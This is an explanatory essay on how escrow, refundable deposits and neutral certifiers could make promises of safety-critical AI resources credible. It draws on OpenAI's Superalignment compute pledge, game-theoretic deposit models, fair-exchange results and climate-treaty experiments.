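# Escrow and Third-Party Verification for Sharing Safety-Critical AI Resources

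## Why promised resources are doubted, and what escrow and verification do

In escrow, a third party holds money or property and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. House buyers, for example, routinely pay a neutral holder, who pays the seller once the title has changed hands. Escrow is often combined with third-party verification, in which a body that neither side controls checks whether the promised thing arrived.

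Escrow and verification matter for AI safety because AI developers and governments sometimes promise safety-critical resources to one another or to the public. These are resources that others need to reduce serious risk, such as computing power for safety research, access to a model for testing, or a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour. Such promises tend to fail either because nobody can tell whether they were kept or because whoever delivers first risks getting nothing in return.

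### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a research team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), also promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date". Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train, run and test AI models. Every team in an AI company wants more of it, so a fixed share for safety was a concrete offer.

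The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune days later, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. According to the sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for "flex" compute, extra capacity that researchers could ask for between budget rounds. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

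The sources were anonymous and disagreed about timing. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned. One said the problem had existed from the start. Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The evidence that the team was short of compute therefore looks fairly strong, but neither Leike nor anyone in Kahn's account said how much it received.

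It is also unclear what OpenAI owed at that point. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the final year. The first reading gives the team 80% of one year's output of the July 2023 chips over four years, and the second gives it 20%. The amount due in the first year ranges from 1% to 20% of a year's output. On the third reading, OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing by May 2024 and still have had until July 2027 to supply the rest.

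The phrase "secured to date" is also ambiguous, because it might or might not cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet switched on. It fixes the base in July 2023, so the promised amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. If OpenAI's capacity rose eightfold, a fifth of the old capacity would be 2.5% of the new.

Later statements made the pledge even less clear. In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research, what steps it was taking to do so and, if it did not plan to, what share safety research was getting. Their letter left out the July 2023 base and widened the purpose from superintelligence to AI safety in general. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep to the 20% over multiple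 years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman's own post, which NDTV reproduced, promised at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company". Neither report gives a figure for compute already delivered.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement gives its position some support. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so the pledge was probably never for the Superalignment team alone. But it also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, which makes it hard to count ordinary product safety towards the 20%.

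A different 20% figure has since appeared in the news and is easy to confuse with the pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the extra compute that OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses. That compute goes to operations, so the figure is not evidence that the company delivered compute for alignment research. It would arguably count under Altman's wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", but almost certainly not under the wording of July 2023.

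### Four doubts

People who call the pledge untrustworthy may have quite different complaints in mind, and the remedies differ too.

One complaint is that the promiser may never have meant to deliver, or may have changed its mind. The refusals that Kahn's sources described fit this complaint, though they don't show that anyone was insincere in July 2023. The same sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over the team's compute. An organisation can make a promise in good faith and then leave the decision about keeping it to people who care less about it.

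Money pledges have the same weakness. When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, it announced that Elon Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion over time. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that, under questioning in court in April 2026, Musk put his contribution "in strict monetary terms" at $38 million. His explanation was that he had lost confidence in the organisation's leaders, which illustrates how donors can doubt what a recipient will do with their money, just as recipients can doubt whether it will come.

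A developer may also promise chips sincerely but be unable to deliver them, because its supplier ships late or a paying customer has already booked them. Kahn's account doesn't establish how far scarcity explains the refusals at OpenAI. Outsiders may not be able to tell for months whether a company is unable or unwilling to deliver.

Promises can also be poorly defined, which was the Superalignment pledge's main weakness. Even a sincere promise that the pledger has the means to keep can't be checked if the parties never agreed what would count as keeping it. The 20% had an unclear base, no schedule, and a purpose that grew over time. Musk's pledge of "as much as" $1 billion had a similar flaw because it set a maximum but no minimum.

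Finally, outsiders may be unable to see whether a promised resource is delivered. Only employees could see OpenAI's compute budget, and Kahn reported that departing staff had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork. The public therefore learned about the shortage only through resignations and anonymous interviews, ten months into a four-year promise. Even payments can be hard to observe. Musk claimed in a 2023 post to have given $100 million, well over twice the figure he gave in court.

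Resolving one of these doubts can leave another unresolved. A perfect meter on OpenAI's data centres would have shown exactly how much compute the team used, but not whether that amount broke the promise. A precise contract would have defined what counted as a breach, but without a meter there would still have been doubt about how much compute the team used.

### What the parties might share

Compute and money are only two of the resources at issue. These resources differ considerably in what happens after delivery, which limits what an escrow can do with them.

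| Resource | After delivery | Can the supplier get it back? | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Each hour of chip time is gone once it passes | The chips, yes; the hours, no | Whether the hours went to the promised work |
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | The recipient can run and copy the model | No; nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Whether the weights belong to the model the supplier actually uses |
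| Evaluation access (permission to test a model) | Lasts as long as the supplier keeps it open | The supplier can end it, but testers keep what they learned | Whether testers saw the parts that matter |
| Safety tools | The recipient can copy and adapt them | No | Whether they work on other companies' models |
| Incident data (records of failures and misuse) | The recipient knows what happened | No | What the supplier left out |
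| Money | The recipient spends it | Yes, until the recipient spends it | Little, if every payment goes through one account |

OpenAI has offered several of these. In 2023 it planned to share the results of its Superalignment work widely and to help make other companies' models safer, which is a promise of safety tools. In August 2024 Altman wrote that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next foundation model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations whose assessors are to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

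Compute and money are consumed when used, so a supplier who shares them has less left, and the recipient can count what arrives. Timing also matters for compute, because a research team that needed chips in 2024 gets much less from the same number of chip-hours in 2027. An escrow agent can't store chip-hours in the meantime and can at most hold a contract that reserves future capacity.

Weights, tools and data are different because the supplier keeps the original after sharing a copy. Delivery itself costs little, but the supplier permanently loses control over how the copy is used. If a government receives a copy of a model's weights and then breaks its side of the bargain, asking for the copy back achieves very little. The order of the steps therefore matters a great deal when exchanging things that can be copied, and putting money at risk will often be safer than relying on the copy's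 return. A neutral party could hold a copy of the weights, but it would then have to protect them from theft.

Incident data is hard to check for completeness, because a recipient can confirm that fifty reports arrived but can't easily confirm that there were only fifty incidents.

### The escrow sequence

Suppose a developer promises a group of universities one million chip-hours for safety research over a year. (The example and its numbers are invented.) An escrow for this promise would work roughly as follows.

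1. **Define the deliverable.** The parties write down the type of chip, the number of hours, the dates and the permitted uses. They also fix the release condition, the event that someone must certify before any money moves. For instance, the universities must have had 250,000 usable chip-hours by the end of each quarter. This step deals with the doubt about definition, and the later steps depend on it.

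2. **Deposit.** The developer pays a sum to the escrow agent, the third party that holds the money. This is a refundable deposit: the developer gets it back if it delivers and loses it if it doesn't. The deposit answers the doubt about intention, provided that it is large enough to matter to the developer, and it binds future managers as well as the ones who signed. It says less about ability, since a company can have cash and no spare chips.

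3. **Deliver.** The developer supplies the compute in instalments. If it turns out to be unable to deliver, the universities find out after one quarter instead of after a year, and they have lost less. Instalments don't create ability, but they expose the lack of it early.

4. **Certify.** A certifier, the person or body that declares whether the release condition has been met, compares usage records with the agreed terms. This answers the doubt about observation, as far as the certifier can trust the records.

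5. **Release or return.** After a good quarter the escrow agent returns a quarter of the deposit. After a failed one it pays that quarter to the universities, who can try to buy chip time elsewhere. The threat in step 2 is only credible if this happens without a fresh negotiation.

6. **Settle disputes.** The developer might say that it offered the hours and the universities never used them. An arbitrator whom both sides accepted in advance decides, within a fixed period, while the agent keeps holding the money. This step catches whatever the definition missed. It also protects the developer from a false alarm, a finding of failure against a party that did deliver.

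In an ordinary sale, the buyer deposits the price with the agent, who pays the seller after delivery, so neither party has to go first and trust the other to follow. When two parties swap resources, each can deposit money as security for its own half of the exchange. The sequence is the same in all of these cases, but they differ in whose money is at risk.

It is important to keep the roles of escrow agent, certifier and auditor separate. The escrow agent needs to be solvent and neutral, and to follow instructions. It doesn't need to know anything about AI, so a bank could do the job. The certifier needs enough expertise and access to judge whether a particular delivery met its condition. The auditor has the broader task of checking a party's claims, such as how a company divides its compute between safety and product work, and reporting what it finds. An audit report doesn't release any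 money by itself, but a certifier may rely on one.

One body can hold more than one of these roles, but combining them may give it a stake in what it decides. An agent that keeps a share of forfeited deposits would profit from declaring failures, while a certifier whose fee depends on the developer's goodwill is tempted to overlook them.

In the Superalignment case, OpenAI made the promise, controlled the chips, kept the usage records and decided what the 20% meant. The intended recipient was a team of its own employees, which had no separate legal status and nobody outside the company to claim on its behalf. A deposit would have needed an outside beneficiary, perhaps a university lab or a public research fund, to collect it if OpenAI never delivered the compute.

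## What game theory says about deposits and neutral holders

A deposit binds a developer only if it is large enough. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to calculate the size needed. That size depends on what a party gains by breaking its promise, how reliably a certifier detects the breach, and who receives the forfeited money.

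Much of this theory starts from the public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the group as a whole but less than one unit to the contributor, so each player would rather let the others contribute. A shared pool of compute for safety research would have this structure if all the contributing laboratories could use the findings.

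### Everyone deposits, or the deal is off

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, proposed a two-stage mechanism for players who answer to no common authority, such as the parties to a climate treaty. In the first stage, each player decides whether to pay a refundable deposit to a neutral institution. If any player declines, the institution returns every deposit and nobody has any obligation. If all pay, each player then decides how much to contribute, and the institution refunds only those who contribute their full agreed share.

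Let c be the agreed contribution, a what one unit costs the player who supplies it, and b the benefit that this player gets from each unit in the pool, whoever supplied it. A player who starts with wealth e and contributes x, while the others contribute Y between them, ends up with

e − ax + b(x + Y).

Each unit the player contributes therefore changes its own wealth by b − a. The model assumes that a is larger than b, so without deposits a player does best by contributing nothing. It also assumes that every player does better when all contribute in full than when nobody contributes, so the outcome without deposits is a failure.

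Now add a deposit d. A player who contributes x instead of c saves (a − b)(c − x) but loses the whole deposit, however small the shortfall. The saving is largest when x is zero, so full contribution is the best choice whenever

d > (a − b)c.

This condition no longer depends on Y. A player with enough money at stake does best by contributing no matter what the others do, so it doesn't have to trust them once the deposits are in. The deposit can be smaller than the cost of the contribution, because the contributor gets some of the benefit back.

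Gerber and Wichardt stress that the institution needs little power. It does not have to collect a fine from a government or company that refuses to pay, because it already holds the money and only has to resist demands for its return. They also expect its monitoring role to be fairly small, since players who want their deposits back can carry the burden of proof. That may be optimistic for compute, where a supplier's usage records are weak evidence until somebody checks them.

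### Three laboratories and a pool of compute

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three laboratories each owe 10 units of compute to a common pool. A unit costs its supplier 1 and brings each laboratory a benefit of 0.5, so a = 1 and b = 0.5. If all three deliver, each spends 10 and gets 0.5 × 30 = 15, a gain of 5. If one delivers nothing while the other two deliver in full, it spends nothing and gets 0.5 × 20 = 10. It gains 5 more by defecting than by cooperating, so the deposit must exceed 5, which matches the formula's result of (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5.

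The table shows one laboratory's gain or loss with no deposit and with a deposit of 6.

| Choice | Other two deliver | Other two deliver nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver 10, no deposit | 5 | −5 |
| Deliver nothing, no deposit | 10 | 0 |
| Deliver 10, deposit of 6 | 5 | −5 |
| Deliver nothing, deposit of 6 | 4 | −6 |

With 6 at stake, delivering is better in both columns.

A deposit of 6 is enough to make a laboratory deliver chips that it has but would rather keep. The model assumes that every player can contribute, so it leaves out a laboratory that already knows it can't deliver. Such a laboratory would gain 10 from the others' compute and lose its deposit of 6, leaving it 4 better off than if it had refused to join and the deal had collapsed. Only a deposit above 10 would keep it out.

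That gap matters for a common argument for deposits. In *The Parched Earth of Cooperation*, Druzin (2016) proposed that governments joining an environmental agreement pay an upfront deposit into a common fund. He put less weight on the penalty than on the signal, because a government that pays gives the others confidence that it is committed. In the three-laboratory example, a deposit between 5 and 10 would be a poor signal, because a laboratory with no chips to spare would pay it too.

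### Why the parties may never start

Paying a deposit is risk-free in the basic mechanism. If another laboratory refuses, the holder returns the deposit, and if the others have all paid, the last payment raises the gain from zero to 5. But if two laboratories refuse, neither can complete the deal by paying alone. Refusal by every laboratory is therefore also an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

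The problem gets somewhat worse once the neutral institution charges for its work. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) models treaties whose members finance an independent enforcer. In Gerber and Wichardt's variant, the institution keeps a fraction ε of every deposit, even if the deal collapses. The refundable part must then still outweigh the temptation, so d(1 − ε) > (a − b)c, and each player's gain from full cooperation must exceed the fee, εd. Under these conditions, they find exactly two equilibria in which players also choose sensibly at the second stage, one where everybody deposits and one where nobody does.

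A 5% fee on a deposit of 6 is 0.3. The remaining 5.7 is still enough to deter defection, but a laboratory that pays while another holds back now loses 0.3, so a laboratory that expects a refusal will refuse as well. If it thinks there is a probability p that both of the others will pay, its expected gain from paying is 5p − 0.3. This is positive for any p above 6%, so paying is worthwhile even with little confidence in the others. If legal work and other costs of joining raise the loss to 2, p has to exceed 40%.

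Unanimity creates a further difficulty. If each laboratory's benefit per unit rises from 0.5 to 0.6, all three gain 8 each from a full agreement, but two could still gain 2 each by going ahead without the third, which would then get 12 without contributing. The third laboratory would therefore rather stay out if it expects the others to proceed. The mechanism prevents this only if the other two would actually give up their gain of 2 each, and they have an obvious reason not to. At a benefit of 0.5 the problem doesn't arise, because two laboratories on their own gain nothing. An agreement can instead take effect once enough members join, as in the experiments that Cherry and McEvoy (2013) ran, but anyone who stays outside can still benefit from the pool without contributing.

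The parties must also be able to afford both the contribution and the deposit. If e is the most that a player can commit, then d + ac can't exceed e. Combined with the smallest workable deposit, this caps the contribution at

c = e/(2a − b).

In the example, a laboratory needs 15 to promise 10 units, with 10 going to supply them and 5 to the deposit. A laboratory with only 12 can credibly promise at most 8 units, however sincere it is.

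Gerber and Wichardt's remedy is to build the public good in steps, returning the deposits after each one so that players can reuse the money. If the laboratories delivered their compute in ten instalments of one unit, each would need a deposit of just over 0.5 at a time, so it would need a little over 10.5 in total instead of 15. This only works if refunds are quick, because a laboratory that has to post its second deposit while the certifier is still checking the first delivery needs money for both deposits. In the published version of the paper, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009), the institution refunds each player as soon as that player contributes.

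### When the certifier makes mistakes

The mechanism so far assumes that the institution always knows who contributed. The extension below uses arithmetic on the three-laboratory example and is not based on a published model.

Let q be the detection rate, the probability that the certifier catches a laboratory that fails to deliver, and f the false alarm rate, the probability that it wrongly fails one that did deliver. Forfeited money leaves the group. A laboratory that delivers now expects 5 − fd, and one that defects expects 10 − qd. Delivering is better when

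(q − f)d > 5.

Joining must also be worth more than staying out, which brings zero, so

fd < 5.

With q = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the deposit must lie between about 7.1 and 50. The workable range changes quite a lot with the quality of the checking:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Deposit must exceed | Deposit must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | No limit apart from wealth |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 50 |
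| 0.5 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 (no deposit works) |

A bigger deposit can make up for missed violations but not for false alarms, because it also raises what honest parties expect to lose. In this example, a deposit can work only if the detection rate is more than twice the false alarm rate. A designer who can improve only one of the two rates can lower the minimum deposit and triple the maximum by cutting false alarms from 0.3 to 0.1 at a detection rate of 0.8.

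These figures are averages, and an honest party may do worse. At a deposit of 10 with q = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a laboratory that delivers expects a gain of 4 and one that defects expects 2, so the deposit favors delivering. But if all three laboratories deliver and the certifier's errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one loses its deposit unfairly. Laboratories that dislike risk would want a lower deposit than the formula permits, or a good appeals procedure.

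In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy (2013) starts from a simple treaty model and then considers imperfect monitoring, uncertainty, partial participation and reputation. The arithmetic above changes only the monitoring. McEvoy also says a penalty must be effective, meaning that it deters violations, and credible, meaning that somebody will actually impose it. The two inequalities address only effectiveness. The penalty is credible because the holder already has the money.

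Reputation could reduce the deposit needed. Suppose a laboratory found to have failed loses 2 in future deals as well as its deposit, whether or not the finding is correct. The lower limit on the deposit at q = 0.8 and f = 0.1 then falls from 7.1 to 5.1. A laboratory that cares a lot about its reputation may need only a modest deposit, while one that expects to leave the field soon needs the full amount.

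### Hostages

Besides pooling resources, two companies might trade them, such as a safety tool for access to a model, and then one of them has to go first.

In economics, a hostage is something of value that a party puts at risk to support its promise. Julius Caesar wrote that the tribes of the Belgae exchanged human hostages when they allied against Rome. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson distinguished credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes alone to pre-empt an advantage. He argued that both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. A company that spends a year adapting its monitoring software to a partner's model has made such an investment, because the work is worth much less if the partner withdraws.

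*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, uses the trust game as its standard case. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. Suppose both players gain 5 if the second honours it, but if the second abuses it, the second gains 10 and the first loses 5. Abuse then gives the second player an extra 5, so if it also means losing a hostage worth more than 5, the second player does better by honouring the trust, and the first can safely give it. The survey also covers uncertainty, the cost of posting a hostage, and how a hostage can compensate the victim and signal what kind of partner the poster is.

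A hostage works only if the poster expects to lose it after cheating and to get it back after performing. If the hostage is money and the other party holds it, that party may be tempted to keep it and claim that something went wrong. The parties then face the same trust problem over returning the deposit that they first faced over who goes first. They can avoid this by using a hostage that is valuable to the poster but nearly useless to the holder, or by giving the money to an escrow agent.

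### Why fair exchange needs a third party

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of the swap, called fair exchange, in which two parties who don't trust each other trade digital items so that either each gets what it wanted or neither gets anything valuable. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner present a proof that no procedure can guarantee this without a trusted third party. They credit the proof to 1980 work by Even and Yacobi.

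The proof supposes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. Two parties, A and B, exchange messages in rounds. Since the procedure works, there must be a first round, n, in which A has enough information to obtain B's item. B doesn't trust A, so B takes part in round n only if an earlier round gave it enough information to obtain A's item. After that earlier round, B could obtain A's item but A could not yet obtain B's. B could have stopped there, so the procedure was not fair.

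The proof assumes that items change hands whole, that either side can stop at any moment, and that the procedure itself has to ensure fairness, without help from a court. Pagnia and colleagues work with a network in which messages can take any length of time, so A can't tell a dishonest partner from a slow connection. Predictable networks don't seem to remove the difficulty, because *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (Garbinato and Rickebusch, 2010) gives an impossibility result for a synchronous model, in which parties can rely on known time limits.

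The theorem rules out a guarantee of safe trade between strangers, but it doesn't show that they can never trade safely, because it doesn't account for incentives. Although B can stop after getting A's item, a deposit, a court or a reputation may make stopping unprofitable.

A deposit also provides something weaker than the exchange the parties wanted. Pagnia and colleagues rank outcomes on a seven-level scale, on which compensation for a missing item ranks below the item itself. A university that receives a forfeited deposit instead of chips therefore gets the lower-ranked outcome.

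Two rules for ordering an exchange are useful for AI resources. If a third party can revoke an item, its owner should send it first, because the third party can undo the transfer if the other side fails to deliver. If the third party could supply an item in its owner's place, the owner should send it second. A payment into escrow should therefore come before a transfer of model weights. The third party can prepare for a default by checking the weights in advance, encrypting them, returning the encrypted copy to the supplier and keeping only the decryption key. This saves storage and prevents a thief who later breaks into the third party's systems from getting the weights there.

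Checking an item is harder for a third party than holding it, because checking requires a description precise enough to test the item against. Pagnia and colleagues point out that a promise such as "high performance" isn't precise enough. Letting the recipient write the test is also risky. They describe a test program that sends the recipient a copy of the item and then reports that the item failed, so the supplier gets nothing in return. They note that one trusted party can carry out the exchange while another validates the items, as an escrow agent and a certifier would.

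A recipient of compute can claim that it arrived too late to be useful, and a third party may be unable to check, because only the recipient knows when it arrived. Pagnia and colleagues mostly set such time-sensitive items aside, though they suggest that trusted hardware on the recipient's side might help.

In "optimistic" procedures, the parties deal directly and call on the third party only if something goes wrong. This saves work, but Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely procedure of this type for signing contracts, a player who holds off calling the third party gives the opponent an advantage.

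### Two deposits and no mediator

Some designers have tried to replace the mediator with deposits that both sides can lose. In the crudest version, which the website NashX popularised, each party deposits the full value of the trade, and all the money is destroyed if either is unhappy at the end. Neither party gains by cheating, but both lose their whole deposit if they quarrel.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed a more selective version for digital goods. The money sits in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. The contract also stores a hash of the file for sale, a short string of characters that works as its fingerprint. The trade goes like this:

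1. The seller publishes the price and the hash and pays in a deposit.
2. The buyer pays in the price and a deposit of its own.
3. The seller sends the buyer the encrypted file.
4. The buyer decrypts the file, compares it with the hash, and either accepts it or sends the contract evidence of cheating.
5. After an acceptance, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. After a complaint, it checks the evidence against the hash and takes the deposit of whoever is at fault, burning whatever remains after the cost of the check.

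Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honesty on both sides is the only equilibrium as long as both deposits are above zero. Suppose that the price is 8, the file is worth 10 to the buyer and each deposit is 4. (These numbers are invented, and they treat a copy of the file as costing the seller nothing.)

| What happens | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends the right file, buyer accepts | 8 | 2 |
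| Seller sends the right file, buyer complains anyway | 8 | −2 |
| Seller signs and sends the wrong file, buyer proves it | −4 | 0 |
| Seller sends an unreadable file, buyer complains | −4 | −12 |
| Seller sends an unreadable file, buyer accepts | 8 | −8 |

The scheme handles the second and third rows well. The fourth is a problem because the contract can't distinguish a seller who sent junk from a buyer who invented the junk to frame the seller, so it takes both deposits and the payment. An honest buyer loses 12, and a malicious seller can inflict that loss at a cost of 4. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover people who will accept a loss to hurt someone else, and suggest larger deposits may help a little.

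The last row looks more serious. Accepting an unreadable file costs the buyer 8 and complaining costs 12, so a buyer who thinks only of money should accept. The seller then collects the price without supplying the real file. This leaves the seller no worse off than being honest, and better off if supplying the real file costs anything. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's list of the buyer's possible moves doesn't include accepting an unreadable file, and their result appears to depend on that omission.

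Their other main assumption, which they acknowledge, is that the buyer and the contract both know the correct hash beforehand. They write that without a way to verify delivery, the problem becomes considerably harder and perhaps impossible to solve without a trusted third party. A hash could show whether a company sent a particular file of model weights, if somebody had already confirmed that those were the right weights, but it could not show whether 250,000 chip-hours were usable or whether a safety tool works.

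The claim to have removed the third party is also only partly true. *Fair exchange in the blockchain* (Roscoe, Chen and Wang, 2018) describes a blockchain as "a sort of trusted third party" made up of many parties that nobody trusts individually. The buyer and seller still depend on outsiders to hold the money and run the program, though no single outsider can take the deposits.

Schwartzbach (2021), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, uses a human arbiter for goods that no program can check. The contract holds the money, and in a dispute each party bets that it can convince the arbiter of its honesty. He proves that honest behaviour is secure in a strong sense if and only if the arbiter is biased in favour of honest parties. A coin toss can replace the arbiter, but then the parties have only a weak incentive to be honest. Similarly, in the three-laboratory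 example, a certifier with q equal to f punishes honest and dishonest parties equally often, so a deposit of any size gives them no incentive to be honest. Accurate checking also costs money, and Mamageishvili and Schlegel (2019), in *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification*, study how to design two-sided deposits that account for this cost.

### Climate deposits and who gets the forfeited money

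The most detailed proposal for deposits between governments comes from climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for industrial countries, had penalties for countries that missed their targets. Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012), in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, point out that these penalties were not legally binding and that countries faced no punishment for failing to apply them.

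Under the alternative proposed by Hovi and colleagues, each country deposits a significant sum when it ratifies the treaty and adds to it every year until the period for cutting emissions begins. At the end of that period, countries that met their targets get everything back and the others lose part or all of their deposit. Their paper illustrates the system with a simplified two-country model and a numerical example involving the United States, Japan, Russia and Europe.

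Their rule of thumb is that each deposit should be at least the country's cost of cutting emissions. This is stricter than Gerber and Wichardt's condition because it does not subtract the country's own benefit from a better climate. In the three-laboratory example, the deposit would be at least 10 instead of just over 5. The larger deposit would still deter defection with an imperfect certifier, as long as q − f is above 0.5. But the money stays locked up for years, while Gerber and Wichardt's later version refunds each contributor immediately.

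A deposit of any size affects only the countries that join the treaty, and a government that dislikes the deposit can decline to ratify. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* (2014) treats participation and compliance as separate problems, and holds that an effective treaty must enforce both.

The members might also agree to waive everyone's penalties. *Enforcing the climate regime*, a game-theoretic study of the Kyoto system, concludes that enforcement has to curb collective as well as individual incentives to cheat. If all three laboratories failed to deliver and each stood to lose 10, they would all vote to return the deposits, and an escrow agent that follows any joint instruction from the parties would have to comply. Giving an outsider a claim on forfeited money makes such an agreement harder, because the outsider would lose money if the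 parties forgave one another.

Choosing that outsider is awkward because every possible recipient gains something from a finding of failure. If the other laboratories share a forfeited deposit of 10 equally, each gets 5, which exactly replaces the benefit it lost (0.5 × 10) when the third laboratory failed to deliver. At a deposit of 20, each gets 10 and would be better off if the third laboratory failed, so it might reject good chips or delay the paperwork. The other laboratories gain from a *false* finding at any size of deposit, because they keep the benefit of the compute and collect the money as well.

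If false alarm rates are equal, sharing forfeited deposits within the group removes the upper limit on the deposit, 50 in the earlier case, for parties that don't mind risk. This is because each honest laboratory can expect to receive as much from the others' mistaken forfeits as it loses through its own. However, sharing also gives every laboratory a motive to influence the certifier.

Burning the money, as Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari do, avoids giving anyone that motive, but it leaves the victims uncompensated. Burning is also hard to carry out if people control the account, because after a default everyone would rather split the money than destroy it. Letting the escrow agent keep it is probably worst if the agent also certifies. A reasonable compromise might be to pay the injured parties no more than their proven loss, send the rest to a cause that none of them controls, and pay the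 certifier the same fee whatever it finds.

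## Controlled experiments on refundable deposits and on auditors

The deposit formula assumes that the parties respond to incentives as the model predicts and whoever certifies delivery tells the truth. Economists have tested the first assumption in laboratories, where volunteers play cooperation games for real money. They have tested the second in the field, notably in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how environmental auditors were assigned work and paid.

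### Agreements that need every member

Cherry and McEvoy's experiment, published in 2013, closely follows the two-stage deposit mechanism but adds a fallback. If too few players joined, those who had joined got their deposits back and the group played an ordinary public goods game, in which anyone could still contribute voluntarily.

When the agreement required every player to join, groups got almost all the gain available to them. When only some players had to join, the deposits were far less effective and in some cases disruptive.

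The three-laboratory example, whose payoffs do not come from the experiment, suggests why. At a benefit of 0.6 per unit, if only two laboratories contribute, they gain 2 each and the outsider gains 12. This is an equilibrium if an agreement needs only two members and nobody contributes without one. A member that left would end the agreement and lose its gain of 2, and an outsider that joined would get 8 instead of 12. But the total gain is 16, compared with 24 when all three contribute.

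The laboratories also have to agree on who may stay out. If they can't, and each joins with the same probability p, a laboratory expects to gain 8p² + 4p(1 − p) by joining and 12p² by staying out. The two are equal when p is one half. The agreement then fails half the time, and the average gain per laboratory is 3 instead of 8.

A partial agreement might even do worse than no agreement. Players in public goods experiments often contribute something without enforcement, and those left outside an agreement may feel less reason to contribute.

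Unanimity is a more realistic rule for a handful of AI developers than for a climate treaty with nearly two hundred countries, so the encouraging part of the 2013 result is arguably the part that applies to AI. However, the experimenters decided who was in the group. In AI, somebody would have to decide which companies and states must agree, and a new developer could appear after the others had signed. A company whose signature is essential could also hold out for special terms.

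### Deposits too small to deter

In the three-laboratory example with a benefit of 0.5, a deposit of 3 is too small to deter a laboratory from breaking its promise. If the others deliver, a laboratory gains 5 by delivering and 7 by keeping its compute (10 minus the forfeited deposit of 3). A laboratory interested only in its own payoff would pay the deposit and then keep its compute.

People in the laboratory did better than that. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, tested "non-deterrent" deposits of this kind and concluded that they still help a group cooperate. They interpret the deposit as a way to coordinate. Presumably many players are willing to contribute if they expect others to, and seeing everyone pay a deposit gives them reason to expect it. The agreements also remained highly effective when players were uncertain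 how much the public good would be worth. That is encouraging for safety research, where nobody knows in advance what a given amount of compute will achieve.

Setting deposits for AI developers on this basis would be risky. A volunteer who contributes gives up a modest sum, while a developer may give up chips it could use to overtake a competitor. The volunteers also had the means to contribute, so the experiment is little evidence of how a laboratory with no chips to spare would behave. A small deposit might help start cooperation among parties that already want it, but I would not expect it to stop a party that joined in bad faith.

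### Pledges that cost little to keep

An enforcement scheme may also affect how much the parties promise. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), participants could pledge an emissions target, subject to a majority vote. In some treatments, anyone who missed the target paid a financial penalty. In others, participants' ratings of one another determined who received an extra, non-monetary environmental prize. The researchers tested pledges, penalties and ratings separately and together.

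Most participants joined the agreements and met their pledges, but the pledges were too weak to matter. None of the three mechanisms reduced emissions.

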